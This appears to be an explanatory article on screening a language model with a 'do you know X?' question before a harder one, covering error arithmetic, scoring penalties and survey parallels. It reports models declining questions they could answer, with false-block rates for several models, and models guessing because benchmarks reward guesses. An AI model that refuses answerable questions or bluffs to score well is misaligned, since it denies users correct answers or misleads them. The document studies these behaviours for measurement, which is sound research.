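# Asking a language model whether it knows the background before asking a harder question

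## What a prior knowledge check is and how it works

A prior knowledge check is a yes/no question asked of a language model before a harder one, to find out whether the model knows the person, thing or fact that the harder question depends on. If the model answers no, the asker skips the harder question (the target question). The check is used to measure or reduce hallucination, in which a model gives a specific answer that is false or invented as if it knew it. Survey researchers have long screened human respondents in a similar way, and people do it in conversation too. In the dialogues used in *Towards Negotiative Dialogue for the Talkamatic Dialogue Manager* (2024), speakers often asked "Do you know on what street the person lives?" instead of asking for the street directly, which made it easy for the other speaker to say no.

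Suppose someone asks a model where the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival took place. The festival is fictional, and Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up its name by recombining parts of real ones. The question presupposes that the festival exists, and a model that accepts this might reply with a cinema and a founding year. A prior knowledge check first asks, "Do you know the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival?" If the model answers no, it is never asked about the location, so it has no occasion to invent one. If it answers yes, it is still asked the original question, and the check has achieved nothing.

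A prior knowledge check only helps if a model answers the short background question more reliably than the harder question that follows. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that this can happen in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, when they asked several models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 replied that they are, but when asked separately whether tigers lay eggs, it replied that they do not. Bloom, OPT and Jurassic-1 also got the first question wrong and the second right. A fifth model, MACAW, got both wrong, so a check would not have helped it. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT already handled such questions well. They hypothesized that the models had the knowledge but the question failed to activate it, because absurd assumptions rarely appear in natural text.

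There is also a theoretical reason to expect yes/no judgements to be easier. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that producing a valid answer implicitly involves judging whether each candidate is valid. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, a model's error rate in producing text is at least twice its error rate in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. But in the proof they sort statements using the probabilities the model assigns to whole statements, so the result doesn't show whether a model's stated "yes" is reliable.

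### The procedure

Someone first has to choose the premise to check, which is easy with the festival but may be harder when a longer request mentions several names. Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, automated the choice in an early version of the full procedure. Their software picks out the named things in the user's message, joins fragments (so that "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis" become one event), drops everyday words and tests the model's familiarity with the rest. Rarer names count more in the result.

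*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) asked three commercial models, "Do you know of a specific real person named", followed by the name. The instructions told the models to answer from their own knowledge, to say no unless they knew of someone with exactly that name, and not to guess. A separate field let them report a similar name they knew. When a name differed from a celebrity's by a single edit, such as one changed letter, the models pointed to the celebrity between 66% and 95% of the time. With looser wording, they could easily have said yes to those names.

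A model may not answer the check with a yes or no. In speech, "Do you know the street name?" is usually a request for the street name, and a model may take it that way and try to give the name. One remedy is to require a one-word answer. Another is to compute a score from the model's probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which gives a score between 0 and 1. Changing the cut-off on this score makes the check stricter or laxer. An even stricter method, used in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), is to ask a model what it knows about a person and credit recognition only if it gives a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess or derive from the prompt.

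After a yes, the target question goes out. After a no, whoever runs the check can stop, or can redirect the question by looking the thing up and asking again with the retrieved text attached. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with Beyfortus, at the time a newly approved drug. Without a check, the model Vicuna-13B gave false information about it. With one, the low familiarity score triggered a search, and the model then answered correctly from the results. (They computed that score indirectly and did not rely on the model's own yes or no.)

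The two questions can go in the same conversation or in separate ones. Park and colleagues use separate conversations so that the model's answer to one question cannot influence its answer to the other.

Last, a careful operator records which questions were withheld, because the results don't show how the model would have answered them. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) shows how to use such a record. The model can refuse questions on the first pass, but on the second the prompt requires it to answer every question it refused. The correct answers show where refusal was unnecessary.

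### Knowledge, existence and premise

"Do you know X?" is a knowledge check, "Does X exist?" is an existence check, and a premise check tests whether what a question assumes about X is true. A model can pass one and fail another. For example, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) includes a false-premise request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019. A model that knows GPT-4 correctly passes the knowledge and existence checks. Only a premise check, "Did OpenAI release GPT-4 in 2019?", can catch the error, since the release came in 2023.

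A model may not know about something that exists. If a real film festival in a small town left no mark on the model's training, the truthful answer to "Do you know it?" is no, as it is for the Melbourne festival, but the true answer to "Does it exist?" is yes, which the model has no way of knowing. Measurements of familiarity inside a model have the same limit. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that obscure real names and invented ones scored alike. This does little harm if the aim is only to keep the model from answering from memory, because it shouldn't answer that way about either kind of name. But it means that a "no" can't be taken as evidence that something is fictional.

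Hu and colleagues define a premise as a fact that the questioner and the answerer are both supposed to accept. "How many eyes does the sun have?" is a false-premise question because it assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" can serve as the check because it doesn't assume this. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) draws a more general distinction between whether a model can answer correctly and whether the question is answerable at all.

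Even a truthful yes is weak evidence that a model can answer the target question. A model can know who a person is without knowing their birthday. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), each fact must itself appear often enough in the training text. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but only a few give the year it opened. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, against less than 1% of questions about capitals, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year. Wang and Song found a smaller gap with celebrities. Their models recognised 93–99% of them but gave the right country of residence for only about 87% of those they recognised, though part of that shortfall comes from people whose citizenship, birthplace and home differ. A yes is therefore stronger evidence when the checked premise is closer to the fact needed to answer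 the target question.

### The four outcomes of a check

The check has four possible outcomes. If the model answers yes and has the knowledge, it correctly moves on to the target question. If it answers yes but lacks the knowledge, the result is a false pass. If it answers no and would have got the target question wrong, the check prevents a wrong answer. If it answers no but could have answered the target question correctly, the result is a false block.

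Park and colleagues supply figures for all four. They put short trivia questions to several models and asked, separately, whether the model knew the answer. Their check concerns the answer itself and not some background fact, so a correct answer can stand in for having the knowledge. Multiplying out the rates they report gives these shares of all questions:

| Outcome | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
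|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the answer is right | 81.2% | 89.9% | 78.6% |
| Yes, but the answer is wrong (false pass) | 11.3% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| No, but the answer is right (false block) | 4.0% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| No, and the answer is wrong | 3.4% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The first two rows together give the coverage, which is the share of target questions that someone would still ask after the check. Coverage was about 93%, 96% and 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest false passes and the lowest coverage, and it could answer most of the questions it said it lacked the background for.

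With a check on background knowledge the counting gets harder. A wrong answer after a yes may come from a false pass, or from a model that does know the festival and has never learned its founding year. Anyone who counts all such errors as false passes makes the check look worse than it is. Invented names avoid the problem, because nobody can know a person who does not exist. In Wang and Song's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know 5% of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. (The filter removed only names of fairly prominent people, so a few of these may belong to someone real.)

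A model with a yes bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the truth, produces more false passes. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, the small model Qwen2.5-3B judged nearly every question sound, including the ones with false premises. The larger Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, a small difference to base a gate on. Models can also lean towards "no", which produces false blocks. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes and found that they lean towards "no" instead, in English, German and Polish, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement.

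A biased check can still appear accurate. Park and colleagues point out that if a model gets 90% of questions right and answers yes to every check, its checks will match its performance 90% of the time, even though they carry no information about any single question.

### Measuring hallucination and reducing it

A prior knowledge check can help researchers measure how often a model goes wrong about things it knows, by letting them set aside the things it does not know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sorts errors this way. Each target question asks a model to choose between two candidates, and two preliminary questions test whether it knows the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. One version of Claude answered both preliminary questions correctly on 76% of items, but still hallucinated on 19% of those. These cases made up 61%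 of all its hallucinations, so most of its errors were not due to missing facts. This method is related to the knowledge check but stricter, because it tests the facts directly instead of asking the model whether it knows them.

When the check is used for mitigation, its result determines what the user receives. The system in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) uses a familiarity signal to choose, before the model writes anything, whether to answer from memory, retrieve a source or decline to answer.

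When the check wrongly blocks a question the model could have answered, a product's user misses a correct answer. In a study, the same error skews the sample, since the remaining questions may be easier than the blocked ones. Researchers can avoid this by asking every target question regardless of the check's result and using the check only to sort the answers afterwards, but a product meant to keep made-up answers from its users can't do that.

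Both uses depend on how the scorer treats abstentions and vague answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) excludes explicit abstentions when computing accuracy, so a model that answers only one of 800 questions, and gets it right, scores 100%. Accuracy therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Coverage is 1 by design for a model that has to answer everything. The grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reserve the word hallucination for claims that contradict the reference answer or themselves, or that get a specific, verifiable detail wrong, such as a name or a date, so a vague wrong answer counts as incorrect but not as a hallucination.

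### The one-stage alternative

A simpler remedy is to ask only the target question and permit "I don't know" as an answer. The prompt in *KARL* (2026) lets the model answer "invalid question" when the premise is false and "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge. This approach takes one exchange instead of two. The model also sees the actual question, so it can decline to give a birthday even if it knows the person.

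Permission to say "I don't know" does not always stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this to the way developers test models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score, and a model tuned to such tests learns to guess.

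Splitting the question in two does not remove that habit, and a direct comparison by Park and colleagues suggests that the split alone gains little. They tested three small Qwen2.5 models both ways and measured how often the model's claim to know, or its "I don't know", matched whether it was right. From the smallest model to the largest, the match was 53%, 63% and 62% with a separate yes/no question, and 52%, 60% and 60% with "I don't know" as an option in a single prompt. The separate question asked about the answer itself, so the comparison does not show whether a check on background knowledge, such as whether the model knows the festival at all, would do better.

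## The arithmetic of gains and losses

A check does good by preventing wrong answers and harm by blocking right ones, and simple arithmetic gives the size of both. Call a question familiar if the model has the background for it and unfamiliar if it doesn't. The calculation needs five numbers: the share of questions that are familiar (f), the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions (a₁ and a₀), and how often it says yes to the check on each kind (y₁ and y₀). Suppose for now that, within each kind, a yes is equally likely whether or not the model would get the target question right. Then, as shares of all questions:

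- coverage = f·y₁ + (1 − f)·y₀
- right answers = f·y₁·a₁ + (1 − f)·y₀·a₀
- wrong answers = coverage − right answers − abstentions

The abstentions are target questions that the model declines to answer even though they pass the check. Dividing wrong answers by coverage gives the error rate among questions asked. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) calls the corresponding quantity selective error, and notes that rejecting more cases can lower it but also lowers coverage.

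In an invented example with 1,000 questions, the model has the background for 600 and would get 480 of those right and 120 wrong. It lacks the background for the other 400 and would get 20 right, get 300 wrong and abstain on 80. The check passes 90% of the familiar questions and 30% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Question and check result | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
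| Familiar, yes | 540 | 432 | 108 | 0 |
| Familiar, no | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, yes | 120 | 6 | 90 | 24 |
| Unfamiliar, no | 280 | 14 | 210 | 56 |

With the check, the asker puts 660 target questions to the model instead of 1,000. Right answers fall from 500 to 438, and wrong answers fall from 420 to 198. The error rate among questions asked falls from 42.0% to 30.0%.

More than half of the remaining errors (108 of 198) are on familiar questions, and a better check would not prevent those. Even a perfect check, which passed every familiar question and no unfamiliar one, would leave 120 wrong answers in 600, or 20%.

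The result also depends on the assumption about yes answers. If the model would have got all 60 blocked familiar questions wrong, the error rate would be 22.7% and the check would lose only 14 right answers. If the model would have got them all right, the error rate would be 31.8% and the check would lose 74 right answers. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require data on the blocked questions.

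### What a check does to rankings

If the same model has a yes bias, the check might pass 99% of familiar questions and 90% of unfamiliar ones. The asker would then ask 954 target questions and get about 493 right answers and 389 wrong ones, an error rate of 40.8%. The model's knowledge and its answer to each target question are unchanged, but someone who saw only the two error rates, 30.0% and 40.8%, could easily think they came from two models of different quality.

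This can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a second invented model has the background for 700 of the 1,000 questions and would get 610 right and 330 wrong if asked them all. With the yes-biased check, its error rate is 31.8%. The first model, with the more selective check, has a lower error rate of 30.0%, although it knows less and gives 438 right answers to the second model's 603.

A model could also lower its error rate by saying no more often. If the first model said yes to only 10% of familiar questions and to no unfamiliar ones, its error rate would drop to 20.0%, but only 60 questions would be asked. Withholding questions also lowers the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, even when the questions are chosen at random. Withholding 340 at random would cut the wrong answers from 420 to about 277, while the error rate among the questions asked would stay at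 42.0%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about random withholding. It also compares a model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of those answers right, to one that answers 80%, with 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate and the second has the higher accuracy, but neither figure shows which is better at deciding when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

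Real models show the same problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it has the higher accuracy even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. These models declined questions without a separate check, but the same arithmetic applies when there is one.

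One remedy is to compare systems at the same coverage. If the check gives a score and not just a yes or no, the researcher can move the cut-off until both systems answer equally many questions. Zhang and colleagues also derive an exact formula for what withholding contributes. When the check doesn't alter the answers themselves, it reduces to:

error rate among questions asked = (error rate on all questions − share withheld × share of withheld questions that would have gone wrong) ÷ coverage

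In the example, the model would have answered 222 of the 340 withheld questions wrong, or 65%, and the formula gives (0.42 − 0.34 × 0.65) ÷ 0.66 = 0.30. For the yes-biased check the share is 68%, so a no from that check is at least as good a reason to withhold a question, but it comes too rarely to make much difference.

Zhang and colleagues applied the full formula to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives abstentions zero. Across three models and three sets of questions, they compared it with skipping that training and withholding the model's least confident answers, keeping the share of questions answered the same. With the best of their confidence measures, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, against 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had fewer errors overall, because the training had made the model better at answering. Someone who compared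 only the final error rates would have wrongly concluded that the training had made the model better at choosing when to decline.

### When the check pays

Whether 222 fewer wrong answers are worth 62 fewer right ones depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and a withheld answer or an abstention scores 0. Without the check, the model in the example scores 500 − 420c, and with it, 438 − 198c. The second score is higher when c exceeds 62/222, or about 0.28. In general, the break-even penalty is the number of right answers the check blocks divided by the number of wrong answers it prevents.

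The yes-biased check has a lower break-even penalty, about 0.22, because it blocks so few right answers. But at c = 1 it adds only 24 points to the score, while the more selective check adds 160. An operator can use the break-even penalty to decide whether a check is better than none, but not to choose between two checks.

The same calculation applies to a single question. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when p is more than c/(1 + c). Kalai and colleagues built their 2025 proposal for "explicit confidence targets" on this rule. Each test question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t). Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 text prints 2 for the middle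 one, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

A break-even penalty of 0.28 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.22. That is also the model's accuracy on the blocked questions it would have tried to answer (62 right out of 284). A check therefore raises the score when the model's accuracy on such questions is below the target. At a target of 0, which is how most benchmarks score, a check that blocks even one right answer lowers the score.

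*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading errors against refusals to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived optimal rules for when a classifier should reject a case. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should appear in the question itself. They argue that if the test-taker doesn't know the penalty, no single model can be best at every level of caution, and developers will disagree about which level is fair. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale, on which a target of 0.85 gives 0.15 points for a right answer and deducts 0.85 for a wrong one. It also points out that this incentive doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

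Here are the scores in the invented example at the penalties that Kalai and colleagues suggest:

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | No check | Selective check | Yes-biased check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 438 | 493 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 240 | 104 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −760 | −156 | −673 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3,280 | −1,344 | −3,006 |

At a target of 0.75, the selective check raises the score by 604 points but still leaves it below 0, the score for asking nothing. When the model attempts a question that passed this check, it is right 69% of the time, so at any target above 0.69 the operator needs a better check or a better model. Real models often score below zero too. In the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all did so at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 when answering without any filter.

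The same experiments provide figures for a real break-even point. They tested a filter that has the model answer twice and withholds the answer if the two versions disagree. Unlike a knowledge check, the filter acts after the model has answered, but it also gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro it reduced right answers from 71% to 61% of all questions, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. The filter therefore breaks even if a wrong answer does about 0.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The same calculation gives roughly 0.2 for GPT-5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. The filter lowered plain accuracy for all four models, but it would benefit any user who thinks a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

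The right value of c depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym expansion, which may do little harm, with an invented elevator capacity limit. If the operator looks up blocked questions instead of dropping them, a "no" is worth more than 0 points, and the check improves the total score at a lower value of c. In the example, if each lookup were worth 0.2 points on average, the 340 blocked questions would add 68 points. That is more than the 62 points lost by blocking right answers, so the check would improve the score even with no penalty for errors.

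The mix of questions matters as much as the check. If the same model, with the same selective check, had the background for 950 of the 1,000 questions, the check would block about 78 right answers and prevent 45 wrong ones. It would then be worth using only if a wrong answer did more than 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good, up from 0.28 times. A test set full of invented names can therefore make a check look far more useful than it would be in a product where false premises and unknown names are rare.

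Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a related problem when moving a filter from one set of questions to another. Moon had 12 versions of small open models answer each question and then judge, in a new conversation, whether the answer was correct. Moon used one dataset, TriviaQA, to work out how to convert these judgements into probabilities. The filter then withheld answers whose probability fell below a target on another dataset, PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure things. At a target of 0.75, the filter let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than withholding everything. When Moon swapped the two datasets, the filter was too cautious. An operator should therefore estimate the break-even cost on questions like the ones users will ask.

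The small models in Moon's study mostly failed to do the arithmetic themselves when told the target. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is taking the stated penalty into account.

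### The missing answers

The example so far has included how the model would have done on the blocked questions, which an operator would not normally know. A researcher who actually withheld those questions would have only the 660 results. The model's accuracy on the questions asked, 438 out of 660 or 66%, overestimates its accuracy on all 1,000, which is 50%.

The shortcut would work if the missing answers were missing at random, meaning that the model would have done as well on the withheld questions as on the others. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the observed data would determine the answer under this assumption. But a knowledge check is meant to withhold questions that the model would get wrong, so the better the check works, the less the assumption holds. In the example, the model would have got 18% of the withheld questions right, against 66% of those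 that passed the check.

Without any assumption about the blocked questions, the researcher can only give a range for the model's accuracy. It runs from 43.8% (438/1,000), if the model would have got every blocked question wrong, to 77.8% (778/1,000), if it would have got them all right. The range is 34 points wide because the check withheld 34% of the questions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the general method to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989 for surveys and other data with missing outcomes. The statistician William Cochran had tried worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

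A weaker assumption than missing at random can narrow the range. If the researcher assumes that the blocked questions are no easier for the model than the rest, the upper end falls from 77.8% to 66.4%. The yes-biased check prevents fewer errors, but it blocks so few questions that the range for overall accuracy is much narrower, from 49.3% to 53.9%.

GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions in SimpleQA unanswered and got 43% of the rest right. If it had tried them all, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 16.0% to 79.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right, which is near the bottom of that range and about half of what we would predict by assuming it does equally well on the questions it skipped.

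### Asking every question anyway

There is no such gap if, as described earlier, the researcher asks every target question and uses the check only to sort the answers. The researcher then counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for yes and for no. In the example, there are 438 right answers, 198 wrong answers and 24 abstentions after a yes, and 62, 222 and 56 after a no. The researcher can work out the number of false blocks, the break-even cost and the true accuracy from those six figures.

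Researchers can also reuse one set of answers to test many checks. They can try a stricter cut-off or a different wording without asking the target questions again, and can compare two models at the same coverage. Requiring an answer to every question also separates what a model knows from how readily it declines. When Kalai and colleagues told both OpenAI models to answer everything, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which reversed their accuracy ranking. Their rates of wrong answers, which had differed widely, were now close, at 76.7% and 79.3%. Most of the gap under ordinary prompting had come from GPT-5-mini declining more often.

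A product's operator can give the model a random sample of the blocked questions and grade its answers without showing them to users. In the example, the operator could usually estimate the model's overall accuracy to within two or three percentage points by sampling 100 of the 340 blocked questions. Without the sample, the possible range is 34 points wide.

The wording of the target question still matters, because a model told never to abstain may give a different answer than it otherwise would. This affected Moon's comparison of the questions that models declined on their own with an equal number that had the lowest P(IK), the probability a model gives, before answering, that it knows the answer. Graded on the answers given under the never-abstain prompt, the models' own choices lost about 6 fewer right answers per 100 declined questions than P(IK) would have, though the margin of error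 included zero. After correcting for answers that changed between prompts, the models' own choices lost more right answers than P(IK) would have, about 8 more per 100 with one correction and 2 more with another.

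## What surveys of people show about screening questions

People also answer questions about things that don't exist, and survey researchers used preliminary questions to deal with this decades before language models existed. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on opinions that people don't really hold, reports that 33% of the sample took a side. When the interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, no more than 10% did, according to the textbook page *Other problems with polls*. Offering that answer removed more than two thirds of the invented opinions, and the rest correspond to a model's false passes.

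Smith also describes a national survey in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but extremely obscure laws, and 26–31% of people offered opinions. People who do this often seem to guess the law's meaning from the question. Some pick an answer blindly to avoid admitting ignorance, and a few seem to mistake the law for another one. One of the two laws was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people apparently assumed from its name that it was a measure against inflation, and supported it for that reason.

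These people had an opinion of a kind, so they could have honestly said yes to "Do you have an opinion on the Monetary Control Act?" They would have found it harder to say yes to "Have you heard of it?" A language model can also infer a lot from a name, so a check should ask whether the model knows the subject, not whether it can discuss it.

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked randomly chosen groups different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people give opinions on such issues largely because they feel pressure to answer, which comes from how the question is asked and how the interviewer handles a "don't know". Models have no obvious counterpart to embarrassment in front of an interviewer, but training that rewards guessing can have a similar effect, and the wording of the question matters for models as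 well as people.

An earlier question can add to the pressure to answer a later one. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics did so more often, and the link was stronger when the interviewer asked about their interest first. They may have found it awkward to admit ignorance just after saying they follow politics. Similarly, a model that has just said it knows a festival might be more likely to answer a harder question about it as if it did, because its earlier "yes" is now part of the text it continues. That is a reason to ask the two questions in separate conversations, as Park and colleagues did.

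Ignorance of a relevant fact doesn't always make an answer worthless. In one study that Smith reviews, 62–83% of people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion on it. Some may have been bluffing, but someone who opposes minimum wages on principle can sensibly oppose an increase without knowing the current rate. A screening question about the current rate would wrongly exclude that person. Screening a model would likewise wrongly exclude its answer if the check tested background that the target question doesn't require.

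### An extra option or a separate question

Survey researchers can include a filter in the main question as an extra answer, or ask it as a separate question first. Schuman and Presser's best-known experiments used an extra answer. In one, interviewers for a 1974 US national survey asked half the respondents whether their local courts were too harsh on criminals or not harsh enough. The other half heard the same question with the added option of saying they did not have enough information about the courts. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, compared the results with those of a 1982 repeat. The last row of the table is calculated from their percentages.

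| | 1974, standard | 1974, with option | 1982, standard | 1982, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "don't know" | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Said "not harshly enough", among those with an opinion | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The option greatly increased the number of "don't know" answers but barely changed how the remaining opinions divided. The people it screened out can't have been answering at random, because random answers would have pulled the standard version closer to an even split. Subtracting one version's results from the other's suggests that about 79% of these people in 1974, and 93% in 1982, would have said "not harshly enough" on the standard version. These estimates are rough because different people answered each version.

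This is good news for a pollster, because the missing opinions resemble the ones that remain. But that isn't always the case. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, a preregistered online experiment from 2024, found that offering "don't know" did affect estimates of American public opinion. Unlike a pollster, an operator who uses a knowledge check on a model wants the withheld answers to be much worse than the others, since otherwise there is no point in withholding them.

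The US election surveys of 1956 and 1960, which Smith describes, are the closest human equivalent to the two-stage check. The interviewer read out a statement, such as that the government should cut taxes even if it meant delaying other important things, then asked whether the person had an opinion on it. Only those who said yes were asked whether they agreed, and they could still reply that they weren't sure or that it depended. On average, people with no opinion made up 61% of those who did not take a side in 1956, and 53% in 1960. Most of the rest had an opinion but could not choose a side. So even when people answer the screening question honestly, much of the abstaining happens at the main question, which must still allow it.

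A separate question may work better than an extra answer option. Olson, Watanabe and Smyth (2018) found that it was better at screening out people to whom the main question did not apply, but people can judge that more easily than the limits of their own knowledge. Park and colleagues found a small gain from splitting the question for Qwen models, which is more direct evidence about models.

### What "don't know" hides

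People who answer "don't know" to a factual question may still know something. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued in 2001 that standard tests of political knowledge miss this. If two people have the same partial knowledge, but one guesses and the other says "don't know", the one who guesses gets a higher score. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without a "don't know" option, as in educational testing. The argument also applies to the finding that men score higher than women on these tests. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* notes that researchers usually count "don't know" as a wrong answer, so a difference in willingness to guess can look like a difference in knowledge.

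To test Mondak's claim, a researcher can press people who said "don't know" for their best guess. This measures false blocks, but some guesses will be right by luck. If a question has k options and those who know nothing choose evenly among them, then

share who really knew = (share right − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

With three options and 40% of guesses right, only 10% of those people knew the answer.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked people who had answered "don't know" to guess, and found that they did no better than chance. Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from experiments in two national surveys. Discouraging "don't know" produced many more right answers to multiple-choice questions, but mostly through luck. On open-ended questions, where luck helps much less, the gain was real but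 small. *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a post on the blog What People Know, explains that encouraging "don't know" can make the public look less informed, so researchers needed to know whether that picture was accurate.

People who say "don't know" to an opinion question seem more likely to have an answer they could give than people who say it on a political knowledge test. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments and found that people chose "no opinion" more often late in a survey and when they were making little effort. Leaving the option out did not make the recorded opinions less consistent over time. Some people were apparently choosing "no opinion" to avoid the work of forming an answer. Smith adds that others say "don't know" out of privacy, shyness or politeness, or to gain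 time to think. The difference from knowledge tests makes sense, because people can often form an opinion on the spot but can't work out the name of a judge they have never heard of.

The reassuring result about factual questions does not carry over to models. In the trivia test by Park and colleagues, each of the three commercial models could answer more than half of the questions it had said no to: 54% for GPT 5.2, 78% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the much harder SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini correctly answered only about 9% of those it had left unanswered when Kalai and colleagues made it answer everything (assuming that its other answers stayed the same). How often a model can answer a question after saying no therefore depends on the model and the questions. An operator can measure this by asking the blocked questions anyway and, if they are multiple-choice,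 correcting for lucky guesses as the surveys do.

The number of people who say "don't know" to a question also indicates how sure the others are of their answers. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half of the variation in the average confidence of those who answered it. If models behave similarly, a "yes" deserves less trust on topics where the check often produces a "no".

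### Learning to say no

Many surveys use filter questions about a person's own life, such as "Have you ever held a part-time job?" A yes leads to several more questions about dates, hours and industry. In the interleaved format, these follow-ups come straight after each yes. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks all the filter questions first, so that people can't yet know that a yes leads to more questions.

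Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, brought together four sets of data in which researchers had assigned people to a format at random. The last two columns give the share of filter questions to which people said yes. (One table in the paper seems to have the two format labels the wrong way round, but the text and the regression results make clear which is which.)

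| Survey | Filter questions | Follow-ups per yes | Grouped | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch online panel, April 2012 | 13 | 2 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Dutch online panel, May 2012 | 13 | 2 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
| US, face to face, 2013 | 16 | up to 6 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Germany, by telephone, 2011 | 18 | 4 | 42.4% | 37.9% |

In most of these surveys, people said yes to about one fewer filter question on average in the interleaved format than in the grouped format. The US difference is smaller and could be due to chance. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) found that the gap grew as people went through more filter questions, and that it was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Both findings suggest that people learn to say no to get through the survey faster.

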